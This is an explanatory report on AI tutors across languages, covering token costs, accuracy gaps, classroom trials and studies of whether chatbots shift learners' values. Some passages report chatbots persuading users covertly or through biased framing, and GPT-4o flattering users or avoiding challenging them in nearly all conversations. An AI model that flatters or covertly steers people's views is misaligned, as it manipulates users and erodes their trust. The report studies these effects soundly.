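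### Words cut into pieces

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. Developers choose the tokens from common sequences in a large sample of text, most of it usually English. A common English word therefore has its own token, while a word in another language may need several, sometimes one for each character.

When a lesson takes more tokens in one language than in another, it can cost more because companies charge for each token. It can also arrive more slowly, because models write one token at a time, and leave less room for a textbook chapter or the earlier conversation, because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once.

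Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted the tokens in 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. They then estimated the monthly bill for a customer-service bot, and the same arithmetic works for a tutor. Suppose that in an average English chat GPT-4o reads 800 tokens, at $2.50 per million, and writes 400, at $10 per million:

cost of one chat = (800 × $2.50 + 400 × $10) / 1,000,000 = $0.006

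If pupils hold 100,000 such chats a month, the bill is $600 in English. In other languages, both token counts rise by the ratio that Arimbur and colleagues measured:

| Language | Tokens compared with English | Tokens per chat | Monthly bill | Text that fits in the model's limit, compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1,200 | $600 | 100% |
| Hindi | 1.57 | about 1,890 | $944 | 64% |
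| Marathi | 1.82 | about 2,180 | $1,089 | 55% |
| Odia | 5.01 | about 6,010 | $3,004 | 20% |

Even in Odia a chat costs only about three cents, but a bill five times as high could determine whether a school system offers the language. The real difference would be smaller if each chat included a long system prompt in English, because the prompt costs the same whatever language the pupil uses.

The problem is shrinking. Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, compared with 1.57 times with GPT-4o's. Odia needs only 1.43 times as many with a tokenizer from the Indian company Sarvam AI. Prices also differ more between models than between languages, since GPT-4o costs 16 times as much in English as Sarvam's largest model. (Arimbur and colleagues work for a company that has its own tokenizer, though they did not include it in these comparisons.)

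Somide (2026) reports in *The African Language Tax* that GPT-5's tokenizer uses 35% more tokens per word for Hausa than for English, 42% more for Igbo and 85% more for Yoruba. For Amharic, which has its own script, it uses more than seven times as many as for English. These figures are rougher than the Indian ones because Somide compared tokens per word instead of total tokens. A Zulu word often expresses what English needs several words to say, so the same content in Zulu probably takes fewer extra tokens than the ratio implies. Yoruba has many short words, so it may take more.

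Splitting words into more tokens also goes with lower accuracy. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages, including Yoruba and Hausa. On average, the models scored about 30 percentage points lower than in English. For ten of the models, they also compared accuracy with the number of tokens per word in each of five subjects. Languages with more tokens per word had lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, though only 12 were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. This pattern does not show that splitting causes mistakes, because a language with little training text is likely to have both more splitting and less accurate answers.

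The gap also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o1, the best of the 11 models, lost 11 points in elementary maths and 22 in microeconomics. All these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

### Four teaching tasks in seven languages

A model can answer exam questions well and still teach badly. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested six models on tasks that a tutor or teacher might do, in Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian, Czech and English:

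| Task | What the model did | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting misconceptions | Chose which of four misconceptions lay behind a wrong maths answer | Agreeing with experts |
| Giving feedback | Chose one of four comments on a wrong answer | Picking the comment written for that answer |
| Tutoring | Helped a weaker model, playing the pupil, to correct a solution | The pupil model reaching the answer without being told it |
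| Grading translations | Marked a translation, and a copy with one word replaced at random, from 1 to 5 | Giving the spoiled copy a lower mark |

Guessing would give 25% on the first two tasks and about 40% on the last. The questions for the first two came from Eedi, the platform in the UK trial.

The models spotted misconceptions almost as well in other languages as in English. GPT-4o scored between 94.5% and 97.6% in all seven languages when its instructions were in English. Choosing feedback was hard in every language, and GPT-4o scored only 53% even in English. The models often picked the comment meant for the correct answer, on the grounds that it gave the pupil the most information.

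Tutoring had the largest differences between languages. The score combined the share of conversations in which the pupil model reached the answer (s) with the share in which it did so without the tutor giving the answer away (a):

tutoring score = 2 × s × a / (s + a)

In English, GPT-4o had an s of 96% and an a of 93.5%, for a score of 94.7%. In Telugu, s was 77.5% and a was 37%, for a score of 50.1%. The pupil model reached the answer in most Telugu conversations, but GPT-4o had told it the answer in about half of those. Telugu speakers might get a different style of teaching from the same tutor, even if nobody intended it.

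GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest average scores, 76.9% and 74.3%, and Gemini's scores varied least between languages. Mistral's model scored at least 65% for tutoring in five languages but 2.9% in Telugu and Czech. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 50%, mainly because it scored poorly on feedback and gave away most of the answers when tutoring, in English as well as other languages.

Some of the gap may come from the test, because software translated the questions. The researchers read a sample of the translations and found them decent but harder to follow than the English. Comparisons between models in the same language are therefore more reliable than comparisons with results in English.

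On the tasks other than tutoring, the models averaged 71.6% with English instructions and 66.2% with translated ones. Gupta and colleagues recommend keeping instructions in English, partly so that English-speaking developers can check the model's reasoning. A school that took this advice could have a tutor that speaks Hindi to pupils but follows instructions many of their parents can't read.

### Answers that leave things out

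Pupils also use tutors to look things up. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model 54 factual questions suitable for middle and high school, in 12 languages. For each question they listed words that a good answer should contain. An answer to "What is photosynthesis?" should mention sunlight, carbon dioxide and glucose, for example. Bilingual people scored the answers in four of the languages:

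| Language | Expected words present, larger model | Expected words present, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97% | 94% |
| Farsi | 87% | Not reported |
| Hindi | 77% | 51% |
| Hebrew | 69% | 27% |

The evaluators also rated errors from 1 (none) to 3 (clearly wrong). The larger model scored 1.09 in English, 1.13 in Hindi and 1.06 in Farsi, so its Hindi and Farsi answers were about as accurate as its English ones, though less complete. Only Hebrew was noticeably worse, at 1.44. Some expected words may also have been lost when Google Translate turned the answers back into English for checking.

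A missing fact is harder for a pupil to notice than a false one. She may find out in an exam that her tutor left glucose out of its explanation of photosynthesis, but she may never find out that it left a rival inventor out of a history answer. The questions were mostly about science and grammar, so they do not show that shorter answers favour one side.

### When a model plays the pupil

Another way to test a tutor is to check whether its hints help. In *Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback*, Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) had one model tutor another on 250 primary-school maths problems. The pupil model tried each problem, and if its answer was wrong, the tutor model wrote a hint and the pupil model tried again. The researchers tested 352 settings by combining 11 languages, two tutor models, two pupil models, two languages for the pupil's instructions and four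 ways of producing the hint.

They measured improvement relative to the pupil model's starting score:

gain = (accuracy after the hint − accuracy before it) / accuracy before it × 100

The relative gains look so large in low-resource languages partly because the pupil models started from lower scores. A rise from 10% to 13% is a 30% gain, while a rise from 60% to 66% is only a 10% gain.

The abstract concludes that hints work especially well in low-resource languages when they are in the pupil's own language. The detailed results give only partial support for this. These are the gains with the larger tutor model when the pupil's instructions were in the language of the problem:

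| Pupil model | Languages | Gain from English hints | Gain from hints in the problem's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | High-resource | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| Aya-8B | High-resource | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Low-resource | 12.1% | 14.9% |
| Aya-8B | Low-resource | 27.6% | 20.5% |

Home-language hints did better than English hints only for Mistral-7B in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Thai, Telugu and Swahili). In all other cases English hints did as well or better, and Tonga and colleagues call English the most preferred strategy.

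We can't infer much about children from either result. A pupil model has its own capability gap, and may use an English hint well because it was trained mostly on English. Many children who speak Telugu or Swahili at home understand that language better than English. The trials of mother-tongue teaching in Africa suggest that such children often learn more when they understand the language of the lesson, and a model that is better at English than Swahili can't reproduce that effect.

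A model playing the pupil doesn't get bored or pretend to understand. It also learns nothing lasting from a hint, because the experiment only tests whether it can correct its current answer. Simulations like this can help a developer find a tutor whose Swahili hints are wrong or confusing, but choosing which language to tutor pupils in requires tests with real pupils.

The same weakness affects Gupta and colleagues' tutoring scores. In Czech, GPT-4o spotted misconceptions almost perfectly but scored only 43.8% for tutoring. The researchers blame shifts between formal and informal Czech, but the pupil model's Czech may also have been poor.

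### The gap in 2026

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 models on the PluraMath problems, which range from school maths to international olympiads. On average, the models scored 2.15 percentage points lower in the 18 languages than in four high-resource languages. The gap was 0.67 points in Greek and Polish, but 4.86 in Amharic and Chuvash, a language of about a million people in Russia. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much less across languages than those of smaller models.

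A gap of 4.86 points is larger than it sounds, because most of the models scored below 20%. The scoring also gives more weight to harder problems. If a₁ to a₄ are a model's accuracies from the easiest level to the hardest, its score is:

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15

The hardest level makes up more than half of the score and the easiest a fifteenth, so the overall scores are a poor measure of how well a model can help a student with percentages. The researchers also limited each answer to 2,000 tokens, and models often reached the limit before finishing. This probably lowered scores most in languages whose words are split into many tokens, at least when the model reasoned in those languages.

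Native speakers who read some of the models' reasoning found it less coherent in the lower-resource languages. Most of the models they checked often switched to English partway through. Telling models to reason in English from the start made little difference to their scores.

A study from Luxembourg is closer to school maths. Colbus and Hosseini-Kivanani (2026), in *Does Math Reason the Same Across Languages?*, tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, in English, German, French and Luxembourgish. On primary-school word problems, these were its scores when it gave only an answer, and when it worked step by step five times and took the most common result:

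| Language | Answer only | Step by step, best of five votes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| German | 64.8% | 71.2% |
| French | 66.9% | 69.1% |
| Luxembourgish | 33.5% | 51.5% |

The extra work helped most in Luxembourgish, but the model still got nearly half the problems wrong, and a school would have to pay for five answers instead of one. A single step-by-step answer also took longer in Luxembourgish, at 7.6 seconds compared with 5.7 in English. Software translated the problems and the researchers checked only a sample, so translation errors may account for some of the drop in accuracy and could help explain why the model did so much worse even in German and French than in English.

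A language can be low-resource without being neglected or poor. Luxembourgish, for example, has official status, government support and a close relative in German. But its similarity to German can also cause problems. *Why Low-Resource NLP Needs More Than Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that large commercial models commonly confuse the two languages.

Answers outside maths are also worse in some languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports consistently weaker answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. A model graded the answers. To check whether it was simply marking Hindi down, the researchers translated some of the Hindi answers into English, and they concluded that it was not.

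English does not always come out on top, however. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, gave three models and 480 native speakers the same short reading test in 12 languages. One item read: "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary." The question was whether Mary had deceived Lucy. These are some of the shares of correct answers:

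| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

GPT-4o also did better in Catalan than in English, although Catalan has far less text, so the amount of training text can't fully explain the differences in scores. Moskvina and colleagues suspect that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others. Translation problems probably don't explain the Japanese scores, since people found the test slightly easier in Japanese than in most languages.

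But this test was narrow. It used 40 short yes-or-no items and models from 2024 and early 2025. A model that misreads a passive sentence in English may still explain fractions better in English than in Catalan. The results are a good reason to test a tutor in each language instead of assuming that it works best in English, but they are little evidence that tutors work well in Yoruba, which none of the 2026 accuracy tests above included.

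### What happened in classrooms

In a randomised trial of the World Bank's programme in Benin City, De Simone and colleagues found that pupils in the programme finished 0.31 SD ahead of the comparison group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. They were 0.23 SD ahead on English alone. Girls gained more than boys, and pupils who started with higher marks gained more than the rest.

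The comparison group had no extra sessions, so the gain includes the effect of up to 18 more hours of English with a teacher in the room. The chatbot's share of the gain is unknown.

In Ghana, Henkel and colleagues tested Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use on WhatsApp. Its short lessons followed an international framework of maths skills. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) reports that pupils who used Rori for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months improved by 0.37 SD more than those who did not. These sessions were extra teaching time on top of their normal lessons.

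Both tutors taught in English. This was hard to avoid in Benin City, where English was the subject, but the trial therefore didn't test how well the chatbot would have taught maths in Edo, the main local language. Stronger pupils gained more, as they did with the English textbooks in Kenya. Language may be part of the reason here as well, though stronger pupils might also have asked better questions.

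Neither trial reported any measure of values, so it is unclear whether the pupils in Benin City picked up new ideas about family or work along with their English.

### Whether a weak tutor pushes pupils towards English

If an AI tutor works less well in some languages, this could affect pupils' values as well as their marks. A pupil who gets muddled answers in Yoruba may switch to English, and then read accounts of history or family life that reflect English-language sources. This is plausible, but nobody observed it in these studies, because the tests of models involved no pupils and the field trials didn't give pupils a choice of language.

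In PluraMath, native speakers saw models switch to English while solving problems in other languages, so a pupil who writes only in her own language may still get some English back. Schools also have reasons to choose English, which is cheaper, usually works better, and is official policy in Nigeria.

Pupils who switch to English may have reasons other than a poor tutor. Kemi will sit her exams in English, and many Nigerian children who speak Yoruba well have trouble reading it. To separate these causes, a tutoring company could check whether pupils who write in both languages switch to English more often after a bad answer in Yoruba than after a good one.

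Even a pupil who switches to English may lose less local framing than the argument suggests. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that asking in a local language changed models' answers without bringing them much closer to local values. Models are probably weakest in the languages with the least text, and their answers in those languages may contain little of a local view for the same reason. Russian is different, because a pupil who stops using it is less likely to hear about Popov. But she also has less reason to stop, since models already work well in Russian.

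Kemi's own words may matter more than the model's. She might frame an essay question in terms of *ọmọlúàbí* in Yoruba but in terms of a daughter's rights in English, and the tutor would answer the question she typed. This is also a guess. Any advice about which language she would learn more maths in is a guess too, because neither field trial compared a fluent English explanation that a pupil half understands with a weaker one in the language she speaks at home.

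## Whether learners take on a model's values

The trials in Benin City and Ghana left open whether a tutor changes pupils' values. If Kemi reads a tutor's comments and corrects her essay but keeps the same views, the tutor's leanings matter much less. Researchers have begun to test whether conversations with chatbots change people's views, but mostly with adults and rarely in lesson-like settings.

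### Chatbots told to change people's minds

In Hong Kong, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, aged about 23 on average, to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. In one case, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their judgement, and four with a chatbot that steered clear of morality. If someone's first rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for strictness. These were the average ratings:

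| Chatbot's aim | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first row covers only 26 people, because the others had no low ratings to raise. Opinions on how severely to punish the acts changed much less consistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that they didn't notice the persuasion. But people can like someone even when they notice that person trying to persuade them.

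The sample was small and young, and each participant discussed only four cases with the persuasive chatbot. This chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer twice, so the change could reflect drift rather than persuasion. The steady average in the last row can't rule this out, because it combines high and low ratings whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

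Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One chatbot argued from moral rules, and the other argued for whatever outcome was best overall. Immediately afterwards, each group favoured its own chatbot's way of thinking by 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations (SD) more than the other group did. Two weeks later, the gap was still 0.53 to 0.73 SD. Participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered a verdict without adopting the principle behind it. In a second experiment, however, the shifts carried over to opinions on public policy.

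Chatbots may be no better than people at changing someone's views. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper college tuition. On a five-point scale, the chatbot shifted Americans' views by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, 0.21 and 0.20 points of those shifts remained. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself a human or an AI.

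### Framings and suggestions

A tutor is more likely to choose which facts to stress than to argue with Kemi until she gives in. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of framing on 336 American adults. Three chatbots gave the same accurate facts about defence spending, but two framed them in terms of particular values, such as pacifism, to favour either lower or higher spending.

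People's preferences moved toward the framing on average, but many people resisted. About a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts became firmer in their original view, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases. Some of this may be chance, since people's answers vary when they answer twice. The researchers left out 178 of the 514 people they recruited, mostly because they did not finish, and those who disliked their chatbot may have been more likely to quit.

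AI writing suggestions can influence people even when they don't use them. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received autocomplete suggestions that the researchers had biased towards one side. These writers ended up almost half a point closer to that side on a five-point scale, including those who had used none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

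Warnings did not protect them. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that his team told people, before or after they wrote, that the AI was biased, and that "nothing helped". A note under Kemi's chat window that the tutor can make mistakes probably wouldn't help either.

Just reading AI-written text may shift people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results on disputed issues. Those whose page included a slanted AI summary reported attitudes closer to the summary's position than those who saw no summary.

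### Chatbots with no side to argue

In all these experiments, the researchers introduced the bias themselves. An ordinary AI tutor has only the leanings it got from its training and instructions, so tests of chatbots that weren't told to persuade are more relevant to Kemi.

In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), UK adults talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes, while a comparison group only recorded their own views. All 616 participants rated feminism before and after on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Relative to the comparison group, ratings shifted 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when the model held that view, 0.38 points toward "too far" when it held the opposite view, and 0.37 points toward "not far enough" when it had no assigned position.

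This suggests that the model's leaning had an effect, but ten minutes of discussion gives people more to think about than a short recording does. The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. Good arguments may also be easier to find on one side of that topic.

The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in nearly all the conversations. This was unrelated to how far their opinions moved, but people it treated this way found it more persuasive. Asking pupils whether a tutor has influenced them may therefore reveal little.

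The experiment closest to Kemi's essay is by Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas. In one, an 18-year-old wants to be a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law. In another, a 23-year-old is about to move away from a sibling he helps care for. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

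For the second dilemma only, 150 participants first talked it through with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The system prompt instructed the model to be a "thinking partner" and never recommend a decision or argue for a value, much like the usual instructions for a tutor. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations in the dilemma.

The researchers adjusted for how generously each person used the six-point scale, then calculated:

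personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Conservation covers tradition, conformity and security, while self-transcendence covers concern for others. The multipliers are the numbers of questions about each category. A positive score means someone gives more weight to personal interests than to social ones.

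All the groups scored slightly below zero at the start. After the conversations, the three chatbot groups' scores had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 SD) more than those of the group that only read, and ended above zero. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, as people rated their own success as more important but hardly lowered their ratings of concern for others.

The direction of the shift matches the audits in which models' advice favoured personal choice. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so the extra time for thought could explain part of the shift. The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which involved no AI.

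A shift that brief could still affect what Kemi writes while the chat is open, or what she decides if the essay is really about her. But it is poor evidence that one conversation would change her general outlook, and nobody knows whether hundreds of such conversations would change it.

Models can also change what people write about themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. Some received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi.

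Only 5 of the 36 Indians who received suggestions wrote about Christmas, about the same share as among Indians who wrote without them. With suggestions, 44% chose an Indian public figure, compared with 54% without, but in groups this small the difference could easily be chance. Suggestions more clearly changed how people described Indian things. An essay on Diwali written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, while one written with AI mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations". The similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when both groups used AI, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American writing towards the Indians', though both effects were small.

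Some of this is bound to happen when one model supplies much of the text, and about half of the Indian participants' writing came from accepted suggestions. The study measured essays, so the participant who left Laxmi out may have felt the same about her afterwards. But pupils also practise explaining their own lives when they write. If a tutor keeps praising a pupil's more general descriptions, she might learn that the particular details of her life don't belong in an essay.

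Learners can change their minds without the tutor imposing its values on them. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with six models shifted people's beliefs in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which people discuss an issue after reading balanced material. If the tutor shows Kemi an argument she had not considered and she finds it convincing, it has done its job. It would be worrying if the tutor always found better arguments for the same side.

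### Two months of everyday use

Nearly all these experiments took place in one sitting, but a field experiment from November 2026 lasted twelve weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. During the other eight, one version argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without seeming odd.

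Over eight weeks, opinions moved by only 0.034 SD, barely distinguishable from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

The researchers' main explanation is that the subject rarely came up. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40% of the users in the covert group never saw a mention of it. But this explains only part of the difference. If the whole effect came from the 60% who did see one, the average among them was:

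0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD

That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so passing remarks seem to have much less effect than a discussion. The chatbot could mention the policy only briefly and at most once per session.

A maths tutor's choice of examples is more like the passing remarks. An essay tutor is different, because a teacher sets the topic and the pupil has to address it. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test of a similar situation in the third week, when they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that either described it favourably or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. This test is probably a better guide to an assigned essay than either of the main results, though the users were adults and the bias was deliberate.

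### What these experiments leave out

None of these experiments studied schoolchildren. Most participants were in the United States or the UK, with small groups in Hong Kong and India, and many were paid to take part online. No teacher was present to point out what the chatbot missed. Most of the conversations were about political or moral disputes, whereas a tutor spends much of its time on topics such as fractions and punctuation.

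*Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) did study ordinary tutoring, with 27 American computing students. Each student had one session with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was an AI, though the same person wrote the replies in both. Students found the feedback about equally useful, but many doubted that an AI could care about them, and some found its praise artificial. The study did not measure values, but it suggests that "well done" from an AI tutor might mean less to Kemi than the same words from her teacher. However, Chen and colleagues found that an AI label did not make an argument less persuasive.

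### Why a school might differ

Repetition is the most obvious reason to expect more influence at school. A pupil might use the same tutor several times a week for years, while most of these participants had one conversation. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. However, judging faces is very different from judging what a daughter owes her parents, and the covert arguments in the study by Velez and colleagues did not become more effective over eight weeks.

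A tutor also has an authority that a chatbot in an online survey lacks. The school has approved it, it answers most questions correctly, and its comments may affect a pupil's mark. China's politics textbooks had similar advantages and changed some of their readers' opinions. But pupils also learn to write what gets marks without believing it.

Age could matter because a 14-year-old may have less settled opinions than an adult. In the open conversations about basic income, people with stronger views shifted less, if anything, though this depended on the method of analysis. Frantzi and colleagues found no difference by age, but their youngest participant was 19.

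There are also reasons to expect the tutor to have less influence on Kemi's values. She also hears about family duty from her parents, people at her church or mosque, and her friends. They know her and will still be in her life next year. Her teacher can dispute what the tutor wrote. In mathematics, the tutor may go for weeks without mentioning anything she has a view about.

It is less clear whether a family with different values protects a child from taking on a tutor's values. In the defence-spending study, people resisted framings that clashed with their own values, which suggests that it might. But Taiwan's textbooks had more effect where fewer people already shared the view of identity they taught. Friends could also spread a tutor's framings if the whole class uses the same tutor.

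### An experiment that could settle it

To find out whether pupils take on a tutor's values, researchers would need to compare tutors that differ only in their framing. Suppose secondary schools in Ibadan assigned whole classes at random to one of three groups for a school year:

| Group | What pupils use |
|---|---|
| Default tutor | An AI tutor as the company supplies it |
| Reframed tutor | The same model and lessons, with examples, questions and comments that give more weight to family duty |
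| No AI tutor | The same amount of extra time with a teacher and printed exercises |

If pupils with the default tutor came to favour personal choice more than those with the reframed one, the framing would be the likely cause. If both tutor groups changed in the same way compared with the third group, the cause would more likely be something the tutors share, such as pupils working alone or constantly being asked for an opinion. Before starting, the researchers would have to send both tutors the same pupils' messages and check that the replies expressed different values. Otherwise, if they found no effect on pupils, they couldn't tell whether the tutors had simply been too similar.

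The main outcome would be pupils' values, measured before the trial, at the end of the year and six months later, because the shift that Rahman and colleagues found had disappeared by the next task. Interviewers with no connection to the tutor could ask the questions in whichever language the pupil prefers. They should use dilemmas that the tutor never discussed, so that pupils can't just repeat its verdicts.

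Researchers should also observe what pupils do, perhaps by asking them to write advice to a younger child by hand or divide a small payment between themselves and a brother or sister. Parents could report whether disagreements at home had changed. Chat records would show how often each tutor mentioned family or personal choice, and tests would show whether the reframing affected learning.

The trial would have to be large. With the usual statistical standards, the number of pupils needed in each group is roughly:

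pupils = (15.7 / d²) × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and m is the class size. The last term, ρ, measures how alike classmates are, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). It matters because 40 pupils who share a teacher and talk to each other provide less information than 40 unconnected ones. With classes of 40 and an assumed ρ of 0.05, the numbers are:

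| Difference to detect | An effect of about this size | Pupils per group | Classes per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 SD | Chinese textbooks on trust in officials | 740 | 19 |
| 0.10 SD | The social media conversation, three weeks later | 4,600 | 116 |
| 0.034 SD | Eight weeks of covert arguments | 40,000 | 1,000 |

Measuring pupils' values before the trial would reduce these numbers, because many of the differences between pupils already exist by then. Even so, a trial with a few hundred pupils could easily miss an effect that would matter across a country.

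Parents would have to know that the tutors differ in their examples and framing, and the school would have to be willing to use either version. Telling pupils exactly what the researchers were measuring could change their answers, so some of the explanation might have to wait until the end of the trial. The company would also have to keep the same model running all year, because an update could change the framing being tested.

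## Ways to adapt a tutor to a place, and how to test them

A school that doubts its tutor's values can make changes without waiting for a year-long trial. The possible changes range from adding a sentence to the system prompt, which is nearly free, to building a national language model, which costs millions, and the expensive ones do not reliably work better.

### Naming the country or community

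The easiest way to adapt a tutor to a place is to add a line to the system prompt such as "Your pupils live in Ibadan, Nigeria", which tends to help more than changing the language.

*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download. With no country in the prompt, all five gave similar answers to survey questions. Naming a country brought every model's answers closer to those of people surveyed there, though a gap remained. For one model, Llama 4, software that automatically tuned the prompt's wording did better than a hand-written prompt. But the software optimised for survey answers, and a prompt tuned that way might not improve a tutor's comments on an essay.

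The benefit also depends on the model and the country. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) measured the distance between models' survey answers and national values, with and without a prompt that named the country. Lower numbers are closer:

| Country | DeepSeek V3.1, not named | DeepSeek V3.1, named | GPT-5, not named | GPT-5, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 252 | 98 | 255 | 253 |
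| India | 168 | 81 | 187 | 128 |
| China | 258 | 180 | 237 | 181 |
| Iran | 154 | 126 | 202 | 203 |
| France | 153 | 209 | 205 | 159 |

Naming Japan in the prompt brought DeepSeek's answers much closer to Japan's but left GPT-5's about as far away as before. Naming France moved DeepSeek's answers farther from France's. The oddest result came from naming Iran, which brought GPT-5's answers no closer to Iran's but cut their distance from China's from 237 to 84, far lower than when the prompt named China. Perhaps GPT-5's answers for Iran reflected only a vague, general pattern for non-Western countries.

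A model can score better on surveys and still produce stereotypes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts that named a country produced stereotyped justifications, and cautions against treating closer scores as faithful representation.

The most detailed evidence comes from Re3Culture, a dataset released in October 2026 and described in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026). For the dataset, 924 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore filled in values questionnaires and answered questions about concrete situations, such as whether neighbours should press each other to limit air conditioning in a heatwave. They gave both their own view and the view they thought their community expected.

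When models played members of these communities, their questionnaire answers moved closer to people's, but their answers about concrete situations did not consistently improve. The models' answers also varied less than real people's. They resembled those of adults under 45 more than those of older adults, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Adding each person's age, sex and background to the prompt did not remove these differences between groups.

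In nearly every community, the models were also closer to what people thought others expected than to what they themselves believed. Yao and colleagues point out that these perceptions can lag behind real opinion. A tutor with "Nigeria" in its prompt might therefore teach Kemi norms that many Nigerians have privately given up.

A country's name is also too crude a guide to people's values, because people rank values differently in different situations. Across the four communities, conformity got more weight than self-direction on questions of law and rights (20% against 15%), but self-direction got more weight on personal life choices (36% against 12%). A prompt that described these pupils as collectivist would mislead a tutor about personal choices like the one Kemi is writing about.

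Spelling out particular norms may work better. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five American work emails into Japanese. When simply asked to translate, it kept the supervisor's first name. When the prompt described the reader as a Japanese supervisor and asked for respectful language, it switched to surnames. Adding a paragraph on Japanese etiquette led it to include job titles and more self-deprecation. None of the prompts made the emails much more or less direct. This was a small study of office emails, but the same approach would suit the tutor's choice between *o* and *ẹ*, since a Yoruba-speaking teacher could write that instruction in one line.

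### Answering in the pupil's language

The best reason to answer Kemi in Yoruba is that she may understand the lesson better. Changing the language does not reliably make the content more local.

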